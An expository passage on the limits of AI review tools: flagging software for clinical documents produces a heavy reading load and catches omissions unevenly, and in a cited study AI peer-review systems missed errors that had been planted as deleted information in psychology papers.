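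Flags can also create a lot of reading. In the main tests, the software flagged 29.3% of the source sentences for consultations and 62.0% for hospital records. For a doctor, checking that many flags is not much different from rereading the whole hospital record. The flags caught about 89% of omissions in both kinds of document in those tests but only 56.7% in the clinicians' reviews, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

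An AI critique can miss the same things the reader misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. An editor who checked only the problems the systems flagged would have had no reason to look for them.
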